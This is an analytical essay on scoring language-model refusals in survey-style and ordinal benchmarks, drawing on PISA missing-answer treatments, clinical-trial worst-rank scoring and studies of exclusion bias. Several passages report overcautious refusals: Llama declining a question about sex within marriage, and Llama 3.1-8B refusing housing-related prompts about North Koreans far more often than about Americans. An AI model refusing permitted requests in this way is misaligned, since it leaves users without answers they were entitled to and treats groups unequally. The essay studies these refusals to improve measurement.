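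The paper proves that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, however uncertain the model is. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way and gave no credit for "I don't know". They conclude that adding a hallucination test won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

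The maximum-error rule also rewards guessing over declining, often much more strongly. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that declines gives up only its chance of guessing correctly, which can be tiny. Under the maximum-error rule on a five-point scale, even a model that knows nothing can answer C, the middle option, and be at most two steps off, so declining adds at least two steps of error. These guesses are less harmful in one respect, since C is never far from the right answer, whereas an invented birthday is specific and wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones, so applying their results to distance scores also requires working out how much error a middle answer can produce.

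### Announcing the price

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the price of an error in the prompt. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1−t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and 9 points at t = 0.9. The threshold may be somewhat arbitrary, but every model receives it in advance.

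The same idea would work on an ordinal scale. An evaluator could tell the model that it loses one point for each step of error and c points for declining, with c below 2. At c = 1, this amounts to telling the model to decline if the expected error of its best answer is more than one step.

Models don't necessarily respond to such incentives, though. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a similar scoring rule, points out that an incentive doesn't ensure that a model knows its chance of being right. Even when models have usable confidence estimates, they often fail to act on them. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would gain 1 point for a right answer and lose anything from 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong one. When the penalty is 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99%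 sure, but the models still answered almost everything. They did better when the researchers applied the threshold for them, using each model's stated confidence. On the hardest test, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score at high penalties from −0.69 to almost zero.

The wording of the prompt seems to affect abstention more than the threshold does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have produced more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

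Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, found much the same with multiple-choice maths questions from which they had removed the right option. On questions that GPT-5-mini always solved when the right option was there, it still chose a wrong option about 13% of the time, whether the penalty was half a point, one point or two. Without an explicit instruction to abstain when no option was valid, it did so 23.5% of the time.

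These models are small or have since been surpassed, and more capable ones may respond better. Moon reports that when Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models with announced thresholds, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains.

Announcing the penalty for wrong answers also doesn't settle how large it should be. Ravikumar recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties, so that readers can choose the one that reflects how much errors matter to them, and shows why with eight models' SimpleQA results from 2024. GPT-4o came second on accuracy. When a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, it fell to sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. When each wrong answer lost two points, the two models that abstained most ranked first and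 second. A system that never answered would have beaten all eight under both penalties. An evaluator using distance scores could likewise report results for several values of c.

### Doubt and policy

The hallucination argument assumes that a question has a right answer and that the model declines because it may not know it. Opinion questions have no right answer, but a distance score treats the public's answer as the target. A model then minimises its expected error by predicting what most people say and presenting it as its own view, or by choosing the midpoint when the prediction is uncertain, and neither habit has much to do with being honest about doubt.

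The rule-of-thumb questions fit better, because a model can be uncertain how many people agree with a statement. But a refusal can still come from policy rather than uncertainty, as when Llama declined to answer the question about sex within marriage.

Ravikumar distinguishes epistemic abstention, which happens when a model's confidence is too low, from prescriptive refusal, which happens when a policy rules out the natural reply. The paper proposes giving credit only for epistemic abstention and leaving policy refusals to safety tests, because mixing them would confuse what a model can do with what its developer allows. By that standard, the maximum-error rule mixes penalties for company policy into a measure of how well a model knows social norms.

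A suitable penalty for refusing out of doubt encourages a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge, while a penalty for policy refusals encourages the developer to drop the policy or have the model answer C instead. Dropping the policy would be an improvement in the marriage example, where the refusal was plainly overcautious, but the benefit is less clear when the policy is meant to keep a company's product from taking sides on abortion. Since "I can't answer that" could express either doubt or policy, an evaluator often can't tell which kind of refusal the penalty applies to.

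### Who acts on the score

A metric changes behaviour only if somebody trains or selects models with it. The models that Galarnyk and colleagues tested are older than ADA-Met, so its penalty can't explain how they behaved. If models barely react to a penalty stated in the prompt, they won't react to one that appears only in a paper's appendix.

Ravikumar separates two ways a benchmark can shape models. Developers may train on its questions, or use its scores to decide which model to release. Ravikumar also considers the objection that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have used honesty training to make their models better at abstaining, without any change to the main benchmarks. He replies that the problem persists, citing a study in which training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. That study compared only two pairs of models, so the reply is not very strong. The honesty training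 shows that developers evidently can work against a bad incentive when they care about the outcome.

Selection can also happen without a developer, because researchers often try several prompts and keep the one with the best score. Under the maximum-error rule, a few refusals could make them discard the prompt that produces the better answers, just as Model P fell behind Model Q.

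## How exams and clinical trials score missing outcomes

Examiners have to score blank answers, and medical researchers have to account for patients who die before their final check-up. Both often record the missing outcome as a failure or as the worst outcome possible. They have better grounds for this than Galarnyk and colleagues do, because they usually know something about the missing outcome.

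### Three ways to score a blank

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, classes a blank question as omitted if the student answered a later one, and as "not reached" if the student answered nothing after it, often because time ran out. In PISA 2018, according to Dai (2021), students omitted an average of 3.6% to 7.4% of questions, depending on the part of the test, and did not reach 0.1% to 12.6%.

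Suppose a student gets 12 of 20 multiple-choice questions right, gets four wrong and leaves four blank. If the examiner counts the blanks as wrong, the student scores 60%. If the examiner ignores them, the score is 12 out of 16, or 75%. A compromise is to give each blank the average mark for a random guess. With four options per question, each blank earns a quarter of a mark, and the score is 65%.

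A more elaborate approach treats skipping as a trait of its own, separate from ability. PISA already estimates ability with item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of a right answer depends on both the student and the question:

chance of a right answer = L(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones, and L is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A second equation describes skipping:

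chance of answering at all = L(ξ − β)

In this equation, ξ is the student's general tendency to answer and β is how readily students skip that question. The model estimates ability and the tendency to answer together. Since more able students tend to answer more questions, skipping many can still lower a student's ability estimate, but no blank is scored as a wrong answer. Rose, von Davier and Xu (2010), in *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)*, compared models of this type with the simpler methods of scoring omissions as wrong or treating them as missing.

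Up to 2012, PISA scored both omitted questions and questions a student didn't reach as wrong. Since 2015 it has scored only omitted questions as wrong and left out those not reached. It still uses the share of questions not reached as one of the background facts that help to estimate ability. Dai (2025) notes that TIMSS 2019, an international test of mathematics and science, ignored questions not reached when working out how hard each question was, but counted them as wrong when estimating students' scores. NAEP, the US national assessment, usually treats blanks at the end of a block as questions the student never saw. But if the last question needs a long written answer, a blank there gets the lowest grade unless the student also left the previous question blank.

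PISA also scores the equivalents of irrelevant answers and format failures as wrong. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) calls them "off-task", a category that covers replies unrelated to the question and cases where a student picks two options when only one is allowed. But if the question didn't work properly during the test, or a human marker's code is missing, PISA treats the answer like a question the student didn't reach and excludes it. Students therefore lose marks for their own failures but not for the examiner's. A model evaluation that followed this principle wouldn't penalize a usable answer when the evaluator's software couldn't read it.

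### The dispute over PISA

Steffi Pohl, Esther Ulitzsch and Matthias von Davier argued in *Science* in 2021 that PISA scores mix what students know with how they take tests, which makes country rankings unfair. They proposed measuring accuracy, speed and the tendency to respond separately, using computer logs of how long students spend on each question. According to Freie Universität Berlin's press release, *Knowledge Alone Is Not Enough* (2021), students in some countries work carefully and answer fewer questions, while students elsewhere finish quickly and make more mistakes. A country's rank can depend on how much weight each habit gets.

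The three researchers also had a practical reason for separating these things. In *Why we shouldn't write off PISA*, an opinion piece in The Educator, they point out that a low score can come from lack of knowledge, low effort or poor time management, and that each may need a different response from schools.

Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, defends scoring omissions as wrong. He first argues against the model that treats skipping as a separate trait. It assumes that, once you know a student's general tendency to answer, a blank on a particular question is no further evidence of whether the student knew the answer. That's hard to believe when students have to write their own answers, since those who have no idea will often write nothing.

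To test this, Robitzsch reanalysed the PISA 2018 mathematics results of 45 countries. The reanalysis included the more flexible Mislevy-Wu model, in which skipping can depend on whether the student would have been right. This model fitted best in 44 countries. On questions with written answers, the typical estimate implies that the odds of skipping were about 14 times as high for students who would have got the question wrong as for those who would have got it right. On multiple-choice questions, where anyone can guess, the odds were only about 1.6 times as high. Of the two simpler approaches, scoring every blank as wrong fitted better than the separate-trait model in 35 countries.

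Robitzsch's simulation shows that the accuracy of scoring blanks as wrong depends on why the simulated students skip questions. Earlier simulations had seemed to show that this scoring produces biased results. When 30% of answers were missing and almost all the blanks came from students who would have been wrong, scoring blanks as wrong estimated average ability as accurately as complete data would have, with a typical error of 0.05, compared with 0.21 for the separate-trait model. When skipping didn't depend on whether the student knew the answer to that question, the error was 0.37 for scoring blanks as wrong and 0.06 for the separate-trait model.

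So the right treatment depends on how strongly ability affects whether people answer, which can vary within a single test. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) examined a test with sections on mathematics, logic and verbal comprehension. It found that ability clearly affected whether people answered a group of mostly mathematical questions, and concluded that penalizing blanks on those was reasonable. The link was weak for the other questions. Pohl and Becker, in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, tested several treatments and found none unbiased for every pattern of skipping. Scoring blanks as wrong was unbiased only in very specific cases.

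Robitzsch also argues that if PISA ignored omissions, a country could raise its score by telling students to skip whatever they don't know. A statistical correction wouldn't solve this problem, because students who followed the advice would change the pattern of skipping that the correction relies on. A country could similarly exploit PISA's current treatment of questions not reached by advising its students to work slowly.

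For a league table, the incentive argument seems stronger than the argument about model fit, and it would still apply if the fit had supported the other side. It also applies directly to language models. But it only supports penalising blanks, not penalising them more than wrong answers, which none of the school tests above does.

### How far the scores moved

Robitzsch compared country averages under 11 treatments of missing answers, on PISA's usual scale, where the average across all students is 500 and the standard deviation is 100. These three countries show how differently the choice can work out:

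| Country | Answers missing | Blanks scored as wrong | Blanks ignored | Mislevy-Wu model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 5.8% | 505.2 | 499.9 | 505.1 |
| Italy | 12.4% | 492.0 | 494.7 | 490.1 |
| Sweden | 12.7% | 491.8 | 501.3 | 497.9 |

Ireland's score drops by about five points when blanks don't count, even though its students' answers are the same. The scale is relative, so leaving out blanks raises the scores of countries with many blanks and lowers the scores of those with few. Sweden gains the most of the three countries, largely because almost half of its missing answers were to questions that students didn't reach.

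Across the 11 treatments, Ireland ranked from 15th to 23rd, the largest movement of any country. Countries moved 2.4 places on average, and six, including Singapore, Estonia and Germany, didn't move. A country's highest and lowest averages differed by a mean of 5.0 points, about twice the typical standard error from sampling students. The choice of treatment therefore matters for countries in the middle of the table, where scores are close, but it doesn't make weak performers rank as strong ones.

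Scoring multiple-choice blanks at the value of a random guess instead of zero changed countries' mean scores by an average of no more than about one point, partly because most omitted questions required written answers and scored zero either way. The choice between a guess-level score and the worst score matters far more under ADA-Met, where the two penalties are much further apart.

Some much larger figures come from research on student effort. Akyol, Krishna and Wang (2018), in *Taking PISA Seriously*, estimated that a country could climb up to 15 places in PISA 2015 if its students took the test seriously. Education Week's *If Students Aren’t Trying on International Tests* (2018) reports that Portugal, ranked 31st, might have come 19th or 16th. The OECD's Ikeda objected that the changes would be far smaller if students in every country made an effort, not just those in one. These estimates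 concern how students behave during the test, so they don't show how much the scoring of blanks matters.

### When death is the worst outcome

Clinical trials have a version of the maximum-error rule called worst-rank scoring. *Worst-Rank Score Analysis with Informatively Missing Observations in Clinical Trials* (Lachin, 1999) explains it with a trial of vesnarinone, a heart failure drug. The investigators assigned 40 patients to the drug and 40 to a placebo, and planned to measure how long each patient could exercise at 4, 8 and 12 weeks. Before the last test, five patients on the placebo and one on the drug died of heart failure. Two more placebo patients became too ill to exercise.

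Leaving these eight patients out would make the placebo group look healthier than it was, because most of them were its sickest members. Lachin instead ranks all the patients by their change in exercise time and places the eight below everyone else. A Mann-Whitney test then compares every patient on the drug with every patient on the placebo and counts how often each side did better. When Lachin ignored the missing patients, the test statistic for all three time points combined was 1.22, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Ranking them last raised it to 2.19. Ranking them by when they died or withdrew, with earlier as worse, gave 2.15.

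Lachin gave the worst rank to only some of the patients with missing measurements. He left out the missing measurements of patients who had lost contact with the study or received a heart transplant. He thought a transplant depended on finding a donor match and didn't show how the disease was progressing. Like PISA, he considered why an outcome was missing before deciding how to score it.

Another vesnarinone trial had assigned the worst quality of life to patients who died. In an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Packer objected that this was bound to suggest that patients who live longer also feel better. Lachin replies that the method gives an unbiased test of whether the drug improves survival, exercise or both without making either worse. If a drug helps one and harms the other, the test has little power to detect a difference.

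Both seem right about different questions. A worst-rank result can show that a group did better overall without showing that its survivors felt better. A reader can similarly misread ADA-Met by taking the combined score as a measure of closeness alone.

ICH E9(R1), an international guideline for drug trials adopted in 2019, describes a related approach called the composite variable strategy. Researchers include an event such as death in the definition of the outcome. For example, they might define success as being alive and able to walk a certain distance after 12 weeks. A patient who dies before then counts as a failure, so there is no missing value to fill in. The guideline also describes other strategies, such as estimating what would have happened without the event, and researchers are expected to choose the one that fits their trial's research question.

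### Ranks and averages on the Rankin scale

Stroke researchers include death in an ordinal scale. The modified Rankin scale runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 5 (severe disability), with 6 for death. Ranking death last only requires judging it worse than disability, as most people do. Averaging the scores also requires assigning a number to how much worse it is.

Here is an invented trial with five patients in each group:

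| Group | Outcomes | Average if death = 6 | Average if death = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 1, 1, 2, 2, dead | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Untreated | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Lower scores are better, so the treatment looks helpful if death is scored as 6 and harmful if it is scored as 10. The result reverses at 9. No fact about the patients determines which number is right, because the 6 is only a label for the last category.

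A rank test avoids the problem. Of the 25 possible pairs of one treated and one untreated patient, the treated patient does better in 18, worse in five and the same in two. Those counts don't change whether death is coded as 6, 10 or 1,000. Lachin insists on ranks for this reason. He suggests that a researcher could enter a dead patient's exercise time as −9999, which would do no harm in a rank test but would make an average absurd.

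ADA-Met is an average, so the number assigned to a refusal affects the score. An evaluator could instead use ranks, comparing two models on each question by which came closer to the reference answer. The evaluator would then not have to decide how much worse a refusal is than a wrong answer, but would still have to decide whether it is worse. For example, Models Y and Z from the first section tie on the first question, and Z is closer on the second. On the third, Y makes the largest error the scale allows, saying that under 1% of people agree when the reference answer is over 90%, and Z refuses. The models draw overall if refusing counts as worse than that error, and Z wins if it doesn't.

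### Where the comparison holds

That decision was easy in the heart-failure trial because a patient who has died can't exercise, and the death came from the disease the trial was studying. Lachin warns that worst ranks are less appropriate when a missing value suggests only a below-average result. Zahraei and colleagues' results on withheld answers indicate that a refusal may not suggest even that.

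The scales differ too, because one end of the Rankin scale is bad for everybody, while neither end of a scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree is worse than the other. A model that refuses has chosen neither end. The maximum-error rule avoids this problem by ranking errors instead of answers, since an error of four steps is clearly worse than an error of one. But a refusal isn't an error of any particular size, so scoring it as the largest requires a separate argument about the harm it does.

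There is an argument for giving blanks on exams no credit, since candidates normally know the rule and can decide whether to attempt an answer. Even then, a blank scores no lower than a wrong answer. NAEP, for example, gives an omitted essay question the lowest grade, which a bad enough essay could also receive. The equivalent penalty on an ordinal scale would be at most the item maximum, the largest error a valid answer to that item could have. The maximum-error rule often gives a larger penalty.

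Tests of factual knowledge are the model evaluations most like an exam. SimpleQA, for example, has an answer key, and a model that declines one of its questions may well not know the answer. Scoring the refusal as wrong is therefore defensible as a measure of knowledge, though it still encourages guessing. A refusal can also reasonably count as a failure when a model labels data, because the user needs a label for every item, whatever the reason one is missing.

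The rule-of-thumb questions fall between exams and clinical trials. An evaluator can check the answers, as in an exam, but the questions that Llama 3.1-405B refused were sensitive and not obviously hard. It makes sense to score those refusals as failures to answer, but not to treat them as evidence that the model doesn't know what people think.

Surveys of a model's own opinions are the least like an exam. They have no answer key, and in Timoneda's experiment Claude's refusals depended on the topic. A model that refuses is more like a person who declines to answer a pollster, and no pollster would record that person as holding the view furthest from everyone else's.

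An evaluator who isn't sure which case applies can look for evidence rather than assume, as Robitzsch did with PISA. Models often refuse a question under one prompt and answer it under another. If the answers to these questions are much further from the reference answers than the model's other answers are, its refusals resemble the blanks of students who didn't know. If they are about as close, the exam precedent gives little support for scoring the refusals as errors. This check can't cover questions that a model refuses under every prompt, and a new prompt may change the answer.

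## Leaving non-answers out of the average

An evaluator who doesn't know how far off a model's missing answers would have been can leave them out of the average. The average then covers only the questions the model answered, but is easy to mistake for its error on all of them.

The earlier formula for refusals shows the difference, with the fixed cost c replaced by u, the unknown average error the model would have made on the missing answers:

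error on all questions = (1 − s) × e + s × u

An evaluator who excludes non-answers reports only e, the average error on the answered questions. This differs from the average error on all questions by s × (u − e), where s is the share of non-answers and u is the average error the missing answers would have had. The difference is zero only if the model answers everything or if u equals e. Anyone who reads e as a score for the whole questionnaire therefore assigns each non-answer the model's average error on the questions it answered.

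### When refusals depend on the answer

Suppose a questionnaire has 80 everyday questions and 20 sensitive ones. If a model answered them all, it would be off by an average of 0.5 steps on the everyday questions and 1.5 steps on the sensitive ones, so its average error over all 100 would be 0.70 steps. In each row below, the model declines ten questions, so its coverage is 90%.

| What the model declines | Error with exclusion | Error after reweighting by topic |
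|---|---|---|
| 8 everyday and 2 sensitive questions, at random | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 sensitive questions, at random | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| The 10 sensitive questions where it would be furthest off | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Exclusion gives the right average when refusals are unrelated to the questions or the errors, which statisticians call "missing completely at random". If the model refuses a random subset of the sensitive questions, exclusion makes it look better than it is, because sensitive questions now make up only 10 of the 90 answers. The evaluator can fix this by counting each sensitive answer twice. The standard name for this pattern, "missing at random", is confusing because the refusals are not random across topics. It means that, within a topic, the chance of a refusal doesn't depend on what the answer would have been.

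The last row has no such fix. The model would be 2.5 steps off on the ten sensitive questions it declines, but the evaluator sees only the ten it answers, where it is 0.5 steps off. A model that would be 0.5 steps off on every question, and declines ten sensitive ones at random, would produce the same results.

Leaving out non-answers can make a model look slightly worse instead of better. In the experiment by Zahraei and colleagues, for example, withheld answers were slightly closer to human data than freely given ones. The evaluator usually doesn't know which way exclusion biases the score. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, warn that evaluators should expect safety-trained models to refuse value questions, and that these refusals are "not a random subset of missing data".

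### The case for exclusion

The main appeal of leaving non-answers out is that every distance in the average comes from an answer the model gave, whereas the maximum-error rule and midpoint scoring both add distances that nobody observed. When there is no underlying answer behind a policy refusal, only the answered questions have distances to average.

For a related reason, *GYROval*, the benchmark of cultural values mentioned earlier, doesn't treat refusals as a sign of a model's values. Refusals partly reflect regulation and safety policy, which differ between countries. A model from a country with strict rules on political speech might refuse more often without holding different values.

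Excluding non-answers can also be reasonable. Somebody who reads a model's answers and ignores its refusals may want to know how close those answers are to people's, which e measures. But e shouldn't appear in a table as the model's alignment on the full questionnaire.

When a model answers nearly every question, its average error on those answers differs little from its error over all questions. Suppose a model is off by 0.6 steps on average on the questions it answers, on a five-point scale, and leaves 2% unanswered. If every missing answer had been four steps off, its error over all questions would be only 0.07 higher. If the missing answers had been as bad as an average random guess, at 1.6 steps, it would be 0.02 higher. With 20% missing, the worst case adds 0.68, which is more than the original error.

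### Comparing models on different questions

Leaving out non-answers also causes a problem when models decline different questions, because each model's average then covers a different set. The usual remedy is to keep only the questions that every model answered.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used this remedy in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, 20 times each, and compared each model's most common answer with the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries. Their alignment score for a question is 1 minus the distance divided by the number of options, so higher is better. Of the 53 questions, counting alternative wordings separately, they dropped the eight that at least one model had failed to answer in all 20 attempts. The table gives the scores of five models before and after this change.

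| Model | Questions answered, of 53 | Score on those questions | Score on the 45 common questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53 | 0.634 | 0.611 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 53 | 0.614 | 0.584 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 0.609 | 0.591 |

The top six places stayed the same, but GPT-5.2 rose from ninth to seventh, passing both versions of Mistral Medium. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over DeepSeek V3 grew from 0.061 to 0.089, although neither model's answers had changed. DeepSeek's original score included all eight of the dropped questions, while Sonnet's included only one.

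Nine of the ten models scored lower on the common questions, so they had been closer to people on the dropped questions they answered, out of eight, than on the rest. A model that declined those questions may therefore have missed a chance to raise its average. In the invented example, the model instead declined the questions it would have done worst on.

The common-question rule makes the comparison fair, but it changes what the researchers are measuring. Most of the eight lost questions were about controversial topics or specific institutions. One asked people to place themselves on a left-right scale, and another asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. The left-right question is probably among the most important for someone who wants to know whether a model shares the public's politics.

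The rule also means that one cautious model's non-answers can determine which questions count for all the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to answer seven of the eight dropped questions. Five models gave 16 non-answers in total, and more questions would have been dropped if these had overlapped less. If ten models each answered 90% of a questionnaire and their refusals were independent, all ten would have answered only about 35% of the questions (0.9 to the power of 10).

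Keeping only the questions that every model answered at least once in 20 attempts doesn't remove all the non-answers. Claude Opus 4.7 still gave no valid answer in 11.8% of its attempts at these questions. A question that a model answers once and refuses 19 times counts as much as one it answers every time.

When Wightman and colleagues resampled the models' 20 attempts, the number of common questions varied between 41 and 45. The scores also changed, partly because some models answered inconsistently. The researchers conclude that a particular model's score "does not carry much meaning", while the differences between groups of people were stable. This fits the earlier finding about group comparisons under ADA-Met, where each model's refusals also affected every group equally.

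A set of common questions can also change over time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) leaves two veterinary questions out of its main comparison because some models refused them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered these questions in one round of data collection but had begun refusing them by a later one. The settings mattered even more. With a manually set reasoning budget, it refused none of 480 requests, but in two other configurations it refused at least 471. Repeating the comparison with different settings could therefore produce a different set of common questions.

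### People skip questions too

Human respondents also left some questions unanswered. In the European Social Survey, 14.9% didn't place themselves on the left-right scale, and 13.2% didn't answer the question about harassment claims. Non-response was below 10% on every other question in the study. The median respondent answered everything, so Wightman and colleagues didn't adjust for skipped questions.

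That is reasonable for the overall average, but less so for the sensitive questions. A model's distance from "the public" on the left-right scale is its distance from the 85% who gave a position. If the other 15% are mostly people who don't think in terms of left and right, no position on the scale would represent them. Four of the eight questions the researchers dropped because of the models were also among those people skipped most, so the comparison loses information about both models and people on the same topics.

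Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) exclude human non-answers more aggressively. In *SCBO*, they have models predict individual people's survey answers and score the predictions partly by mean absolute error. They delete human answers coded as refused, skipped or missing, then drop anyone with too few answers left. This makes sense for their purpose, since a prediction can only be checked against a real answer. But the resulting error describes people who answer most of a survey, and people who often refuse may be harder to predict.

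### Models that drop out altogether

Some scores need a full set of answers, so a single refusal can remove a model from the results. Nguyen and Ahmad tried to place 12 models on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which arranges countries by how traditional or secular their values are and by whether they are more concerned with survival or self-expression. A position on the map combines the answers to ten survey questions, and Nguyen and Ahmad require all ten.

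Only three of the 120 combinations of model and question had no valid answer under any version of the prompt, but they left two models, a sixth of those in the study, without a position. Under all 30 versions, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B refused to rate how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are. AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, refused under all 30 versions to say how proud it was of its nationality, and it refused some other questions under some versions.

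This is a general weakness of rules that require complete answers. A model that independently refuses each of ten questions with a probability of 5% has only a 60% chance of answering all ten. Allowing a few gaps helps, but clusters of refusals can still eliminate much of the data. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, Llama explicitly refused 37 of 1,500 items across 15 runs. The researchers kept a run only if it had at least 14 valid answers out of 16 for every personality trait. They lost five runs, a third of the data, although Llama had refused only 2.5% of the items.

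The loss of AceGPT mattered because it was the best test of Tao and colleagues' theory. They had found that OpenAI's models sit near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map, and attributed this to the models' training data. If that's right, a model trained on Arabic text should sit closer to Arab countries. Nguyen and Ahmad found that all ten models they could place, including the Chinese ones, were on the self-expression side, but they couldn't place the Arabic model.

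Nguyen and Ahmad filled in the midpoint for the national pride question that AceGPT refused to answer. This put the model near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country close by. They present this only as an illustration and reject the method because an invented answer makes the model look more stable than it is.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers less reliable. AceGPT often refused to say how important God was in its life, so the researchers first asked about "the role of God" instead. They measured reliability by comparing how much a model's answers varied between repeated attempts and prompt versions with how much the models differed from one another. With the new wording, the typical ratio of this noise to the differences between models was 1.45, the worst of the ten questions. It fell to 0.95 when they went back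 to the original wording.

Sampling the same prompt again may be a safer way to recover an answer. Nguyen and Ahmad ran the 30 prompt versions at a setting that makes a model's output nearly deterministic. When they allowed more randomness and asked ten times with one fixed prompt, AceGPT answered the national pride question five times. Llama answered the homosexuality question three times but still never answered the abortion question. These answers are useful evidence about the missing ones, though three answers from ten attempts may not be typical of the seven that are missing.

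### When the refusals are the finding

Excluding non-answers can also remove the behaviour an evaluator is looking for. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models for bias against North Koreans and people with mental health conditions. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to a person with a given nationality and diagnosis. The other asked what action to take, for example on housing assistance. Each set produced 360 replies, half about Americans and half about North Koreans.

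All 154 confirmed refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1-8B. On the questions about feelings, it refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones. On the questions about actions, it refused 58 of 60 and 33 of 60. Bias audits often discard refusals before scoring. Here that would have left only two Llama replies to the action questions for North Koreans and 27 for Americans, so the comparison between nationalities would be based mostly on the other two models' replies.

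The researchers scored the remaining replies with seven instruments: two lists of biased or hurtful words, a classifier for toxic comments, and four language models acting as judges. They then put the refusals back and scored everything again. For the four instruments whose results changed noticeably, the table shows the score for replies about North Koreans divided by the score for replies about Americans. A ratio above 1 means the replies about North Koreans scored as more biased.

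| Instrument | Feelings: refusals out | Feelings: refusals in | Actions: refusals out | Actions: refusals in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | No replies flagged | No replies flagged |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |

On three of the seven instruments, putting the refusals back made the treatment of North Koreans look less biased, even though Llama had refused to help them far more often. A polite "I can't assist with that request" contains no biased language, so it usually scores as unbiased. Three other instruments showed little change because they flagged either nearly everything or nothing. The ratios on the seventh, HurtLex, rose only because HurtLex's software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on its list of hurtful words. Without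 that entry, the ratios with refusals included fell to 0.77 and 0.97.

Including non-answers in the average wasn't enough to reveal unequal refusal, because each instrument evaluates one reply at a time and the difference only appears when someone compares the two groups. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias scores.

A mismatch in apostrophes also nearly hid the disparity. The filter looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but 20 of Llama's refusals to North Korean prompts about actions used a curly one. Until the researchers corrected for this, the filter treated those 20 as ordinary replies, so it found 71 refusals instead of 91, and the ratio came out as 1.15 instead of 1.76. Anyone who excludes non-answers depends on the filter in this way, and a reader who sees only the average can't spot the mistake.

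The study is too small to show how common such disparities are. Only one of the three models refused, and its refusals of North Korean prompts may reflect caution about sanctions rather than prejudice about nationality. The instruments measure biased language rather than distance on an ordinal scale, but a similar problem could occur with distance scores. If a model answers questions about one group and refuses similar questions about another, excluding the refusals leaves fewer data points for the second group, and the average doesn't show the unequal treatment.

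### Checking whether exclusion changed the result

Evaluators can test how much exclusion matters by repeating their analysis with scores filled in for the excluded answers. *GYROval*, the most thorough example here, uses 224 scenarios to test whether 20 models keep the same ranking when the topic, the language or the role they play changes. In English, 2,658 of 148,500 outputs (1.79%) were unusable. Only 51 of these were explicit refusals, and most of the rest were blank or unreadable.

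The researchers compared excluding non-answers with replacing each one with the most common answer. They also varied other decisions, such as whether to drop scenarios with fewer than five valid answers, which produced 48 versions of the analysis. They measured agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing non-answers instead of excluding them changed agreement by at most 0.0051, and the other decisions had larger effects. For example, agreement across roles on one of the two value dimensions ranged from 0.716 to 0.741.

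This is good evidence that exclusion did little harm to these rankings, as expected with so few gaps. But the test filled only 1,518 of the 2,658 gaps, and it seems to have missed the most consistent non-answers. The other 1,140 gaps exactly match the 38 cases in which a model gave no usable answer in any of its 30 attempts at a scenario, which would have left no common answer to copy.

Three Russian models, Alice AI, YandexGPT and YandexGPT-Lite, each had 11 such scenarios, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had five. Eleven missing scenarios could shift a model's overall score by up to five percentage points, while the scores of all 20 models span about 29 points. A shift of that size could matter in the middle of the table, where the models' scores are close together.

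## Scoring non-answers as neutral or reporting them separately

An evaluator can score a non-answer as the midpoint of the scale instead of dropping it. This keeps every question in the average, so models that refuse different questions remain comparable. It also seems fair, since a model that refuses to answer a question about abortion hasn't taken a side.

If a refusal on a five-option scale is scored as the neutral option, C, its error is |2 − r|, where r is the reference answer coded from 0 (A) to 4 (E). The error is two steps if the reference answer is A or E, one step if it is B or D, and zero if it is C. One advantage over the maximum-error rule is that a developer can't lower a model's error by replacing every refusal with C.

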